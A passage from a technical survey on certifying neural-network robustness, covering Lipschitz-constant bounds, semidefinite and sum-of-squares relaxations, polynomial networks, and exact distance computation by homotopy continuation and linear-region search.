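A linear program can find the coefficients. The verifier lists every product with at most k factors and gives each an unknown nonnegative coefficient. It then minimizes λ, subject to the constraint that each monomial has the same coefficient on both sides of the equation. The degree k must be at least d. Increasing k never makes the bound worse, and the bounds converge to the maximum of p, though not necessarily to the true Lipschitz constant.

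These programs grow quickly. The program for a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 884 variables, with about 1.5 million products at degree 2 and more than 900 million at degree 3.

### How sparse connections shrink the problem

Latorre and colleagues use the network's missing connections to reduce the number of products. The norm-gradient polynomial is a sum of parts, one for each neuron in the last hidden layer. Each part contains only the variables of that neuron and of the neurons and inputs with a path to it. A sparse version of Krivine's theorem then needs only products whose variables all appear in the same part.

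For m groups of at most q variables each, the number of products is at most proportional to m·q^k. In a convolutional network, a group is a pyramid of neighbouring neurons that widens towards the input. Its size depends on the network's depth and number of channels but not on the image size. In a fully connected network, every group contains all the earlier neurons, so the saving is much smaller.

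The sparse theorem also restricts how the groups can overlap, and a network with irregular connections may not meet this condition. The bounds are then still valid, but they may not converge to the maximum of p.

### Constants of a network for handwritten digits

Latorre and colleagues tested LiPopt on a network with two hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, trained on MNIST. To make the linear programs manageable, they removed 95% of the weights and retrained the rest, without changing the test accuracy. They then bounded the Lipschitz constant of the score for the digit 8.

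| Method | Constant | Relative to the sampled value |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value at 50,000 sampled points (lower limit) | 84.2 | 1 |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 | 1.05 |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 | 1.12 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 98.8 | 1.17 |
| Product of the layer constants | 691.5 | 8.2 |

The true constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, so LiPopt's bound is at most 5% too high. If each pixel changes by up to 0.01, LiPopt bounds the change in the score by 0.88, while the product bounds it by 6.9.

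This is strong evidence that polynomial optimisation can nearly close the gap for a heavily pruned network of this size, but weaker evidence for dense networks. Latorre and colleagues report Lipschitz constants, not verified accuracy, and even an exact global constant can be too high for a particular image. In further tests on random networks, they used interval bounds to narrow the range of each slope around a given input, which gave local constants clearly lower than the global ones.

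### An exact description of ReLU's slope

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, keep the connection between the slopes and the input. For a ReLU neuron that receives the value h, they describe the slope v by two conditions:

v(v − 1) = 0 and (v − ½)h ≥ 0.

The first forces v to be 0 or 1, and the second forces it to be 1 for positive h and 0 for negative h. In the example max(0, x) − max(0, −x − 1), the two slopes can no longer both be 1, so the maximum falls from 2 to the true value of 1. The description still allows either slope at h = 0, so for max(0, x) − max(0, x), where both neurons switch at the same input, it gives a constant of 1 instead of 0.

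Chen and colleagues use sums of squares instead of Krivine's products. To prove that p ≤ λ wherever the conditions g₁ ≥ 0, …, g_m ≥ 0 hold, one looks for an identity

λ − p = q₀ + q₁g₁ + … + q_m·g_m,

in which every q is a sum of squares of polynomials. For equations such as v(v − 1) = 0, the multiplier can be any polynomial. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when one can write it as uᵀQu, where u is a list of powers and products of the variables and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Searching for such matrices is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that solvers can handle at moderate sizes.

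The size of these matrices depends on the order r of the certificate. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Magron and Wang, 2022) states that for n variables it is proportional to the binomial coefficient C(n + r, r). With 784 variables, this gives 785 rows at order 1 and 308,505 at order 2. The order-1 version for quadratic problems, known as Shor's relaxation, is therefore often the only one that fits into memory. Chen and colleagues compromise by using one large order-1 matrix for all variables and many small order-2 matrices for pairs, such as the slope and the input of one neuron.

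They compared the methods on a fully connected MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, using a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. The local constants are for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

| Method | Global constant, time | Local constant, time |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' compromise | 14.56, 12,246 s | 12.70, 20,596 s |
| Shor's relaxation | 17.85, 2,869 s | 16.07, 4,217 s |
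| LiPopt, degree 3 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Sampling (lower limit) | 9.69 | 8.20 |

The best upper bounds are about 50% above the sampled values, a much wider gap than for the pruned network. The local constant took almost six hours to compute.

On smaller random networks with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons, which method gave the tighter bound depended on how densely the network was connected. In a fully connected network, the method of Chen and colleagues gave a bound of 2.68 in 10 seconds, while LiPopt gave 4.68 in 71 seconds at degree 3 and ran out of memory at degree 4. In a sparse network, LiPopt at degree 4 gave a slightly tighter bound, 1.43 instead of 1.45, but took 128 seconds instead of 3.

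Six hours per image would be too slow for verification, so Chen and colleagues computed each constant once, over a region that contains every possible image and its neighbourhood. Checking an image then takes only a few subtractions and multiplications. For the MNIST network, this method certified 98.8% of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.01 and 67.6% at ε = 0.1. An earlier semidefinite method certified 65% at ε = 0.1.

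Raghunathan and colleagues originally trained this network with a semidefinite bound in the loss, which helps explain the high percentages. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) states more generally that Lipschitz certificates can be very loose unless training limits the constant.

Even with an exact Lipschitz constant, the certified radius can be smaller than the true one. For example, the margin 1 − max(0, x − 1) is positive for every x below 2, so the true radius at x = 0 is 2. For any radius ε above 1, the local constant is 1 and the guaranteed margin is 1 − ε, which is negative, so the method can certify only a radius of 1.

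*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that certification with local Lipschitz constants is incomplete on piecewise-linear networks. The limit is easy to see with a global constant, because the edge of the certified set is then a level set of the margin, which consists of flat pieces. The points at a fixed Euclidean distance from a corner of the decision boundary form a rounded surface, so the two cannot coincide. This argument does not apply to a polynomial margin, which can have curved level sets.

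### Polynomial networks have only local constants

A ReLU network has a finite global Lipschitz constant because its slope can take only finitely many values. If a network computes a polynomial of degree 2 or more, its gradient is a non-constant polynomial, which grows without limit as the inputs grow. Such a network has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so any certified constant must be stated for a specific region.

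In the two-input example, the margin of the square network is 5 − 2x1² − 2x2², and its gradient is (−4x1, −4x2). When both inputs are between −1 and 1, the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to at most 8.

| | Square network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the centre | 5 | 3 |
| Constant over the box | 8 | 2 |
| Certified radius | 5/8 | 3/2 |
| True radius | 1.12 | 3/2 |

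The ReLU radius extends beyond the box, which is valid here because the constant 2 holds everywhere. The square network's radius is too small because the certificate applies the steepest slope over the whole distance, while the actual slope is zero at the centre and reaches 8 only at the corners. Shrinking the box helps, since the constant over a box of radius r is 8r. The guaranteed margin is then 5 − 8r², which is positive up to r = 0.79. This is still less than the true radius, because the actual margin falls by only 4r².

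The Lipschitz bound gets looser as the degree grows. If the margin at distance r from the image is c − a·r^k, its slope there has magnitude a·k·r^(k−1). Multiplying this by r gives a·k·r^k, which is k times the true fall of a·r^k.

LiPopt's certificate itself suits polynomial networks well. The gradient is already a polynomial in the inputs, so the verifier does not have to replace slopes with independent variables. In the example it has to maximise −4t1x1 − 4t2x2, and Krivine's products prove the exact maximum of 8 because

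1 + tx = ½(1 + t)(1 + x) + ½(1 − t)(1 − x).

For images the difficulty is size, since a network of degree N leads to a polynomial of degree N in twice as many variables as there are pixels. Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant improves polynomial nets*, judged that the existing optimisation methods would need non-trivial adaptation. They derived a simple formula instead. They write the product form as

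f(z) = C(U₁z * U₂z * … * U_k·z),

where * multiplies entry by entry. If every input lies between −1 and 1, the constant is at most

k · ‖C‖ · ‖U₁‖ · … · ‖U_k‖,

where the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. The formula follows from the product rule. The derivative has k terms, and each contains the slope of one factor and the values of the others, none of which can exceed the norms.

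For the square network, k and all three norms are 2, so the formula gives 16, twice the true constant. The formula also limits the radius one can certify. If C now stands for the difference between the rows of the two classes, the margin on the same box is at most the product of the norms, and the constant from the formula is k times that product. Dividing the margin by the constant gives a radius of at most 1/k, or 0.1 for a network of degree 10, and the radius is that large only if all the factors reach their limits at once. A constant term in the margin, such as the 5 in the example, can raise this limit, but the form above has none.

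### Training for a small constant

Zhu and colleagues use the formula mainly for training. Every ten steps, they replace each weight matrix with the nearest one whose norm is below a chosen limit. The next table shows the accuracy in percent, first for ordinary training and then for training with this projection. The datasets are Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and E-MNIST (handwritten characters), and the attack is 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

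| Data, degree | No attack | Attack, ε = 0.1 | Attack, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 | 87.3 / 87.3 | 5.6 / 49.6 | 0.2 / 29.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 88.5 / 88.7 | 1.9 / 47.9 | 0.0 / 30.5 |
| E-MNIST, 4 | 84.3 / 84.3 | 6.2 / 29.5 | 1.2 / 19.1 |
| E-MNIST, 10 | 89.3 / 90.6 | 2.6 / 37.9 | 0.0 / 20.5 |

The projection greatly improved resistance to these attacks without reducing ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the gain was smaller, from 0.4% to 11.7% at ε = 0.3 for a convolutional network of degree 4. Projection also helped networks that Zhu and colleagues trained on attacked images. For a network of degree 10 on E-MNIST, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 35.6% to 42.2%.

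Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that these figures are not verified accuracies, and the results suggest that the attacks missed some counterexamples. For the degree-4 network on Fashion-MNIST, a one-step attack of size 0.1 left 46.4% of the images correctly classified, while the 20-step attack of the same size left 49.6%, although a well-tuned attack with more steps should lower accuracy at least as much.

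The formula certifies no radius above 0.1 at degree 10, so it could not confirm the robustness at ε = 0.3 even if that robustness were real. Zhu and colleagues say their bounds may not be the tightest and list finding better ones as a goal for future research.

### Bounding the output directly

A constant describes the margin only through its steepest slope. Applying the same certificates to the margin itself avoids this loss. For the square network,

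(5 − 2x1² − 2x2²) − 1 = 2(1 − x1)(1 + x1) + 2(1 − x2)(1 + x2).

Both products are nonnegative on the box, so the margin is at least 1, which is its true minimum. The Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound of only 5 − 8 = −3 over the same box.

ReLU networks fit into this framework too, because the equation y = max(0, t) is equivalent to three polynomial conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y(y − t) = 0.

The last condition makes y equal to 0 or t, and the first two ensure that it is the larger. With one variable per neuron, verification means minimising a linear function under quadratic conditions. A square neuron gives the quadratic condition y = t², and each step of the product form is also quadratic because it multiplies only two quantities. Written this way, both kinds of network lead to the same type of problem at any depth.

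Shor's relaxation makes the problem convex. Let u be a vector containing a 1 followed by all the variables, and let G be the matrix uuᵀ, whose entries are the products of pairs of entries of u. Every quadratic condition on u is then a linear condition on G. A symmetric matrix has the form uuᵀ exactly when it has no negative eigenvalues and rank 1. The relaxation drops the rank condition, which is the only one that is not convex.

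For a square neuron with limits l and u on its input t, this leaves the region between the parabola and the straight line through its endpoints, which is the smallest convex region that contains the curve. For ReLU, one can rewrite y(y − t) = 0 as (2y − t)² = t². The relaxation has a separate entry T in place of t², and the eigenvalue condition guarantees only that (2y − t)² ≤ T. It follows that

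y ≤ (t + √T)/2.

For a single neuron this is no better than the triangle relaxation, and it can be worse. The advantage is that the entries for different neurons are connected. In the ReLU network of the example, let H1 and H2 be the entries for h1² and h2². Since h1² + h2² = 2x1² + 2x2², the relaxation knows that H1 + H2 is at most 4, whereas intervals allow 4 for each. The two square roots therefore add up to at most 2√2, and

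y1 + y2 ≤ (h1 + h2)/2 + √2 = x1 + √2 ≤ 1 + √2.

The margin is at least 3 − 1 − √2, or about 0.59. This proves robustness without splitting and is slightly tighter than BERN-NN's bound of 0.5.

*Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) replaces each activation with quadratic inequalities that it always satisfies. For example, if the graph lies between the lines y = αt and y = βt, then (y − αt)(y − βt) ≤ 0. This covers ReLU and tanh, as well as the sigmoid after subtracting ½ to make its graph pass through the origin. No such pair of lines encloses the square function for all t, but none is needed because y = t² is already quadratic.

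### When the semidefinite relaxation is exact

The relaxation is exact if its solution has rank 1, because such a solution corresponds to an actual input. For one hidden layer of squares over a Euclidean ball, the relaxation always gives the exact minimum, because the earlier calculation with the multiplier μ is its dual. For one hidden layer of ReLU over a ball, verification is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time relaxation is exact for every such network unless P equals NP.

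Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studies the more restricted problem of finding the input closest to x̂ whose output lies within a distance ρ of a chosen target ẑ, rather than any input with a negative margin. For a single ReLU neuron with target 1, Zhang shows that the relaxation is inexact only if x̂ is zero or negative and ρ lies between 1/(1 + |x̂|) and 1.

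For instance, let x̂ = −1 and ρ = 0.8. The output must be at least 0.2, so the nearest input that meets this condition is 0.2, at a distance of 1.2 from x̂. In the relaxation, the variables become vectors that may point in different directions, and the shortest distance is about 1.04. At ρ = 0.4, the best solution's vectors lie on one line and the relaxation is exact.

For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact if the network can produce the target, ρ is small enough and the layer's output at x̂ is not too far from the target. These conditions do not carry over to ordinary robustness, which corresponds to letting ρ grow to infinity while the target moves away. Zhang finds that the relaxation is often loose for that problem, and usually loose for networks with several hidden layers even when the target is fixed.

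Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, prove that sum-of-squares certificates of order 2 give exact bounds when the input set is a box. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer in which each undecided neuron shares inputs with at most one other undecided neuron. It also requires that a pair of neurons depend on their shared inputs only through one common weighted sum, and that each neuron's private inputs be able to switch it on or off whatever the shared inputs are.

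The two-input example does not meet these conditions, because h1 and h2 combine the same inputs in different ways and neither has an input of its own. Image classifiers are even further from meeting them, because many first-layer neurons take the same pixels as input.

### The reach of semidefinite verifiers

The matrix G has a row for every neuron, and solution times grow roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, put the practical limit of ordinary semidefinite verifiers at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware. Depth also causes numerical problems. Solvers work reliably only if some matrix satisfies all the conditions with some margin, and *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that such a matrix tends not to exist as ReLU networks become deeper.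 The upper and lower bounds that verifiers usually add for each neuron can make the problem worse.

Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, reduce the computation by using one smaller matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, removing most neurons that are always on or always off, and solving a single problem for all rival classes together. The table compares their method with two older ones that solve a separate problem for each rival class. The second older method adds inequalities to tighten the bound. Each cell gives the number of correctly classified images that the method certified and the average time per image.

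| Network, ε | Boyer and colleagues | Separate problems | Separate problems, extra inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 × 100, 0.026 | 25 of 96, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s |
| MNIST, 9 × 200, 0.015 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s |
| CIFAR-100, 0.001 | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | 72,136 s for one image | 92,776 s for one image |

Solving a single problem helps when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the older methods needed 20 hours or more for one image. With ten classes the results are mixed, and on the smaller network the new method was both slower and less successful than the older ones. The CIFAR-100 network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly.

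Even the fastest of these runs took more than nine minutes per image. In the comparison with VPN, β-CROWN verified 62% and 73.5% of the images for ReLU networks with the same two MNIST layouts. The networks were trained separately, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that semidefinite bounds are worth their running time on boxes.

The case for semidefinite relaxations is stronger on Euclidean balls. CROWN bounds each neuron separately, which amounts to enclosing the ball in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. SDP-CROWN keeps CROWN's backward pass but takes the constant term of each linear bound from a semidefinite relaxation over the ball, which adds only one parameter per layer.

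A layer of n ReLU neurons whose inputs t₁, …, tₙ lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero shows the effect. Since max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2 and the absolute values add up to at most √n·ρ,

Σ max(0, tᵢ) ≤ ½ Σ tᵢ + ½√n·ρ.

The triangle relaxation gives the same slope but a constant term of ½n·ρ. With 100 neurons, the constant terms are 5ρ and 50ρ.

Chiu and colleagues tested this on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, which is too large for an ordinary semidefinite verifier. SDP-CROWN reached a verified accuracy of 63.5% in 73 seconds per image, while α-CROWN and β-CROWN, two leading verifiers for boxes, reached 2.5% and 5%. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers, the crudest method in this section, gave 47.5% and took almost no time.

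Replacing the ball with a box would loosen the bound even more for a layer of squares. Over the ball, the squares t₁², …, tₙ² add up to at most ρ², but bounding each neuron separately gives n·ρ², which is too large by a factor of n instead of √n.

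## Computing the exact distance to a polynomial decision boundary

For polynomial networks, Alexandr and colleagues compute the largest radius at which robustness holds in Euclidean distance, whereas a bound on the margin shows whether a network is robust at one chosen ε. This robust radius is the distance from the input to the nearest point where another class scores as high as the correct one. If the margin g is a polynomial, the points with g(x) = 0 form a curved surface, and the verifier has to find the point on it closest to the input.

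### Equations for the nearest point

Let ξ be the input and x the nearest point of the surface. The line from ξ to x meets the surface at a right angle, because otherwise one could slide along the surface and get closer. The gradient of g is perpendicular to the surface as well, so the two directions are parallel:

x − ξ + λ∇g(x) = 0 and g(x) = 0

for some number λ. With n inputs, these are n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. Their solutions are the critical points of the distance. They usually include other points besides the nearest one, such as the farthest point of a closed surface.

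With more than two classes, a tie between the correct class and a rival matters only if no third class scores higher there. Including this condition would add one unknown and one equation per remaining class, but Alexandr and colleagues prove that the verifier can ignore it. Among all the rivals' surfaces, consider the point nearest to ξ. If a third class scored higher than the correct class there, the correct class would lead at ξ but not at that point. Because the scores are continuous, the two classes would tie somewhere on the straight line between ξ and that point, which contradicts the choice of the nearest point. The verifier can therefore solve the small system once for each rival and keep the smallest distance.

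In the two-input example, the margin of the square network is 5 − 2x1² − 2x2², so the boundary is a circle with radius √2.5, or about 1.58. For ξ = (1, 0), the equations are

(1 − 4λ)x1 = 1, (1 − 4λ)x2 = 0, x1² + x2² = 2.5.

The first equation rules out 1 − 4λ = 0, so x2 = 0 and x1 = ±1.58. The two critical points lie at distances of 0.58 and 2.58, so the robust radius is 0.58.

If the margin is 5 − 2x1² − 3x2² instead, the boundary is an ellipse and there are four solutions. Two are the same as before. The other two have λ = 1/6 and x1 = 3, which requires x2² = −13/3, so x2 is imaginary. These two solutions do not correspond to any input, but an algebraic method still has to deal with them.

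### Homotopy continuation

Newton's method can find a solution from a nearby starting point, but it cannot tell whether another solution lies closer to the input. Homotopy continuation looks for all of them. It begins with a system G whose solutions are easy to write down and gradually turns it into the system F that one wants to solve:

H(z, t) = γ(1 − t)G(z) + tF(z), with z = (x, λ) and t rising from 0 to 1.

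As t rises, each solution moves along a path. The program predicts the next point by following the path's tangent, then corrects it with Newton's method. The constant γ is a random complex number, so with probability 1 the paths don't collide on the way.

For example, to solve x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0, one can start from x³ = 1, whose solutions are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i. The three paths end at 2 and 1 ± 1.73i. The paths must run through the complex numbers because real solutions can merge and disappear as the coefficients change.

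Finally, the verifier discards every solution whose imaginary part exceeds a small tolerance. It then finds the remaining solution closest to ξ across all rivals and compares its distance with ε.

### The Euclidean distance degree

For a given surface, the number of complex critical points is the same for almost every input. *The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety* (Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues, 2013) named this number the Euclidean distance degree, or ED degree. It is 1 for a flat surface, 2 for a circle, 3 for a parabola, and 4 for hyperbolas and other ellipses. *Euclidean distance degree of projective varieties* (Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang, 2019) calls it a good indicator of the time needed to compute the distance exactly.

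For a quadratic margin, using coordinates along the eigenvectors of its matrix again reduces the system to a single equation, this time in λ. This equation usually has 2r solutions, where r is the number of distinct nonzero eigenvalues. A circle has one repeated eigenvalue, so r = 1. The low count is consistent with the earlier result that verifying a quadratic margin over a ball takes polynomial time.

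Alexandr and colleagues derive the ED degree for networks with generic weights, meaning all weights except a set of measure zero. For one hidden layer with activation t^d, it is

d · [1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)],

where m is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of hidden neurons. For squares, every term in the bracket is 1, so the ED degree is 2m. Extra neurons beyond the number of inputs do not increase it.

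For s hidden layers, each at least as wide as the number of inputs n, the margin has degree D = d^s and the ED degree is

D · [1 + (D − 1) + (D − 1)² + … + (D − 1)^(n−1)].

This is the largest value possible for any surface of degree D. The following table applies the formulas to networks with wide layers.

| Network | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 8 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of squares | 4 | 6 | 16 | 1,568 |
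| One layer of cubes | 9 | 21 | 765 | 3 · 10²³⁶ |
| Two layers of squares | 16 | 52 | 13,120 | 2 · 10³⁷⁴ |
| Three layers of squares | 64 | 456 | 7,686,400 | 5 · 10⁶⁶² |

For a single layer of squares, the count grows in proportion to the number of inputs. In the other rows, each additional input multiplies the count by about D − 1. This faster growth is unsurprising because verification is already ∃R-hard with two layers of squares.

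### Narrow layers

If some layers are narrower than the input, the wide-layer formula gives only an upper limit on the ED degree. Alexandr and colleagues computed the ED degree numerically for several such networks. The last column gives the upper limit.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Activation | ED degree | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | squares | 36 | 52 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | cubes | 333 | 657 |
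| 3 | 2, 3 | cubes | 81 | 657 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | squares | 64 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | squares | 128 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | squares | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | squares | 168 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | squares | 328 | 456 |

Replacing squares with cubes in the network with layers of 3 and 2 neurons raises the ED degree from 36 to 333. Putting the narrow layer first reduces it to 81. With two neurons in the first layer, the scores depend on only two combinations of the inputs, so the formula for two inputs applies and gives 9 · (1 + 8) = 81.

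Layers with a single neuron reduce the ED degree further. With two inputs and square layers of 2, 1 and 1 neurons, the margin has degree 8, but the ED degree is 16 instead of 64. The single-neuron layers compute a function of one quadratic polynomial, so the boundary splits into four conics with four critical points each.

### Why few of the solutions are real

Only real critical points are candidates for the nearest input, and there are usually far fewer of them. Alexandr and colleagues estimate their number for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, activation t^d and random Gaussian weights. With a single input, the boundary consists of the points where the margin is zero, and the expected number of real solutions is

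d/√(2d − 1).

For d = 50 this is about 5, compared with 50 complex solutions. A simulation with 20,000 hidden neurons agreed with the formula.

The square root appears because a random polynomial of this kind oscillates less often than its degree permits. The ratio of its typical slope to its typical size grows only like √d, and so does the number of times it crosses zero. With n inputs, the expected number of real critical points is at most a constant times d^(n/2), while the ED degree grows like d^n. The constant depends on n and on the input, so the theorem does not give a number for a particular network. It also does not cover trained weights or deeper networks.

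Homotopy continuation gains little from this, because it learns which paths end at real solutions only after it has tracked them.

### Tests on small networks

Alexandr and colleagues tested their verifier on networks with 8 inputs, two classes and 6 or 10 hidden neurons. The verifier uses the software package that Breiding and Timme introduced in *HomotopyContinuation.jl* (2017). In the next table, the ED degrees come from the formula for one hidden layer, and the times are averages per input at ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.5.

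| Hidden neurons | Activation | ED degree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | squares | 12 | 0.045 s, 0.055 s |
| 10 | squares | 16 | 0.033 s, 0.034 s |
| 6 | cubes | 189 | 5.8 s, 5.4 s |
| 10 | cubes | 765 | 4.6 s, 4.5 s |

Networks with cubic activations took more than 100 times as long as those with quadratic activations. The wider networks were slightly faster even though their ED degree is higher. This is probably because the starting system depends only on which monomials occur. Both cubic networks expand to full cubic polynomials in 8 variables, so the program tracks about the same number of paths for both. With 6 neurons, most of those paths don't reach a solution.

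The tests covered 160 inputs. For 80 of them, the researchers had trained the network to misclassify a planted point just inside the ball of radius ε. The verifier reported all 80 as not robust, as a sound verifier must. Of the other 80, it reported 34 as not robust and certified 46. The results are good evidence that the verifier finds nearby boundaries, but only limited evidence that it never misses one, because the researchers did not check the 46 certified inputs with another exact method.

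### Attention modules

The attention step in a transformer normally contains an exponential function. Lightning self-attention leaves it out and computes VX(XᵀAX), where V and A are weight matrices and each column of X describes one position in the sequence. Every output is a cubic polynomial in the entries of X. Alexandr and colleagues added a linear layer that outputs two scores and computed the ED degree of the decision boundary, where the two scores are equal.

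All the counts were below those of a generic cubic surface. For 4 inputs, the largest was 39, compared with 45 for the generic surface. For 8 inputs, it was 479, compared with 765, and for 10 inputs, 1,155, compared with 3,069. The table shows how the count depends on the rank of A for 10 inputs arranged as two positions with five numbers each.

| Rank of A | One output per position | Two or more outputs per position |
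|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 88 | 481 |
| 3 | 183 | 1,034 |
| 4 | 239 | 1,144 |
| 5 | 255 | 1,155 |

The number of critical points also depends on how the inputs are arranged. With five positions of two numbers each, the largest count was 117. A low rank makes the boundary depend on only a few combinations of the inputs, and the remaining directions add no critical points. With a single position, for example, the count was 12 for any number of inputs from 4 to 10.

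The generic cubic surface is a crude baseline because its equation contains every possible monomial and the attention polynomial does not. Breiding, Sottile and Woodcock (2020), in *Euclidean distance degree and mixed volume*, derive the ED degree of a surface from the monomials in its equation, assuming generic coefficients. *The algebraic degree of sparse polynomial optimization* (2023) extends this approach to more general problems. Comparing the attention polynomial with a generic polynomial that has the same monomials would show how much of the reduction in ED degree comes from missing monomials and how much from relations between the remaining coefficients.

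The researchers also counted real solutions for a module with four inputs and an ED degree of 17, using 15,000 points on each of several planes through the input space. This count is always odd, because non-real solutions come in pairs, and it reached 9 in one region.

### Searching the linear regions of a ReLU network

Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the boundary between two classes is flat and has ED degree 1. The difficulty lies in the number of regions. One hidden layer of w neurons divides an n-dimensional input space into at most

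1 + C(w, 1) + C(w, 2) + … + C(w, n)

regions. With 8 inputs, that is 64 regions for 6 neurons and 1,013 for 10. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that the maximum grows exponentially with depth.

The number of linear regions in a typical network, like the number of real critical points, is far below the maximum. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that the average number of regions a line segment crosses in a randomly initialised network is proportional to the segment's length and to the number of neurons.

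Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, compute the exact distance with a search called GeoCert. It starts in the region that contains the input and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the distance from the input to each face of the region, including any face where two classes tie, and put the faces in a queue.
2. Take the closest face from the queue.
3. If it belongs to the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the robust radius.
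4. Otherwise, enter the region on the other side, add its faces to the queue and return to step 2.

For Euclidean distance, each face requires solving a convex quadratic program. The search is correct because neighbouring regions share whole faces, so it cannot skip a closer part of the boundary. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) points out that the search can stop in the first region if the decision boundary there is closer than the region's other faces, because the distance to that boundary is then the exact answer.

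Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. The table compares two of their layouts with networks that have the same layouts but use square activations. The counts for the square activations come from the ED degree formula, with the width of the first layer in place of the number of inputs.

| Inputs and hidden layers | On-off patterns, at most | GeoCert, average time | ED degree with squares |
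|---|---|---|---|
| 784; 20, 20 | 10¹² | 21.9 s | 7.0 billion |
| 784; 10, 50, 10 | 10²¹ | 4.8 s | 377 million |

GeoCert can handle these networks because it visits only regions that are closer to the input than the decision boundary. Homotopy continuation cannot order its paths by distance. With a single layer of square activations, however, the polynomial case is easier, since a network with 784 inputs and 20 hidden neurons has only 40 critical points.

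A general mixed-integer solver was faster than GeoCert on both networks, taking 5.8 and 4.0 seconds. Neither method finished within five minutes on a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. Both exact approaches have therefore handled much smaller networks than branch and bound, which only has to decide whether a network is robust at a single ε.

If GeoCert is interrupted, the distance to the last face taken from the queue is still a sound lower bound on the radius. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) gives up exactness for speed. It measures the distance to the plane containing each face, which is easier to compute than the distance to the face itself, and may return "unknown". Homotopy continuation gives no comparable guarantee before it finishes, because any remaining path could lead to a closer point.

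### Numerical reliability

Alexandr and colleagues call their method exact, but their program uses rounded numbers. The dangerous error is losing a real solution, which can happen if the program loses a path or if rounding gives the solution an imaginary part above the tolerance. If the lost solution is the nearest point, the reported radius is too large and the verifier may certify a network that is not robust.

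Such errors are most likely where two solutions nearly coincide. The ED discriminant is the set of inputs for which solutions merge, and the number of real solutions can change only there. In one example with a hyperbola as the boundary, two of the four solutions are real for the input (0, 0) and all four for (10, 0). For the circle in the two-input example, the discriminant includes the centre, (0, 0). Every point on the circle is the same distance from the centre, so the equations have infinitely many solutions and no isolated one for homotopy continuation to find. Moving the input slightly avoids the problem and changes the robust radius by at most the length of the move.

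In the attention experiments, the program tracked as many paths as a generic cubic surface requires. Most of them went to infinity, and the resulting instability made the program lose valid solutions. Alexandr and colleagues therefore constructed one solution by choosing the weights and the input to fit it. They then varied the weights and the input along closed loops, which can turn one solution into another, until new solutions stopped appearing. This stopping rule is a heuristic, so the counts could be too low.

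Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020), in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*, rigorously check each approximate solution by placing a small box around it and applying an interval version of Newton's method. If the result lies inside the box, the box contains a true solution, and if a further condition also holds, it contains only one. The method can also prove that a solution is real.

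These boxes give a proven lower bound on the number of solutions. If it equals a known upper bound, no solution is missing. For example, Breiding and colleagues certified 3,264 real solutions to a classical geometry problem that has at most 3,264. The ED degree formula can supply the upper bound for a polynomial network with wide layers. With narrow layers or attention modules, the true count is below the formula's bound, so ruling out a missing solution this way requires a sharper formula.

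Even a complete list of solutions can omit the nearest point if the gradient is zero there. For example, for the margin x2² − x1³ and the input ξ = (−1, 0), the boundary has a sharp tip at (0, 0), which is the nearest point, at distance 1. Since the gradient is zero at the tip, the tip could satisfy the first equation only if it were the input itself. The system has only non-real solutions, so the published algorithm would leave the radius at infinity and certify every ε, although the margin is negative at (0.1, 0). Networks with wide layers and generic weights have no such points on their boundary. For other networks, a verifier would have to search separately for points where both the margin and its gradient are zero.
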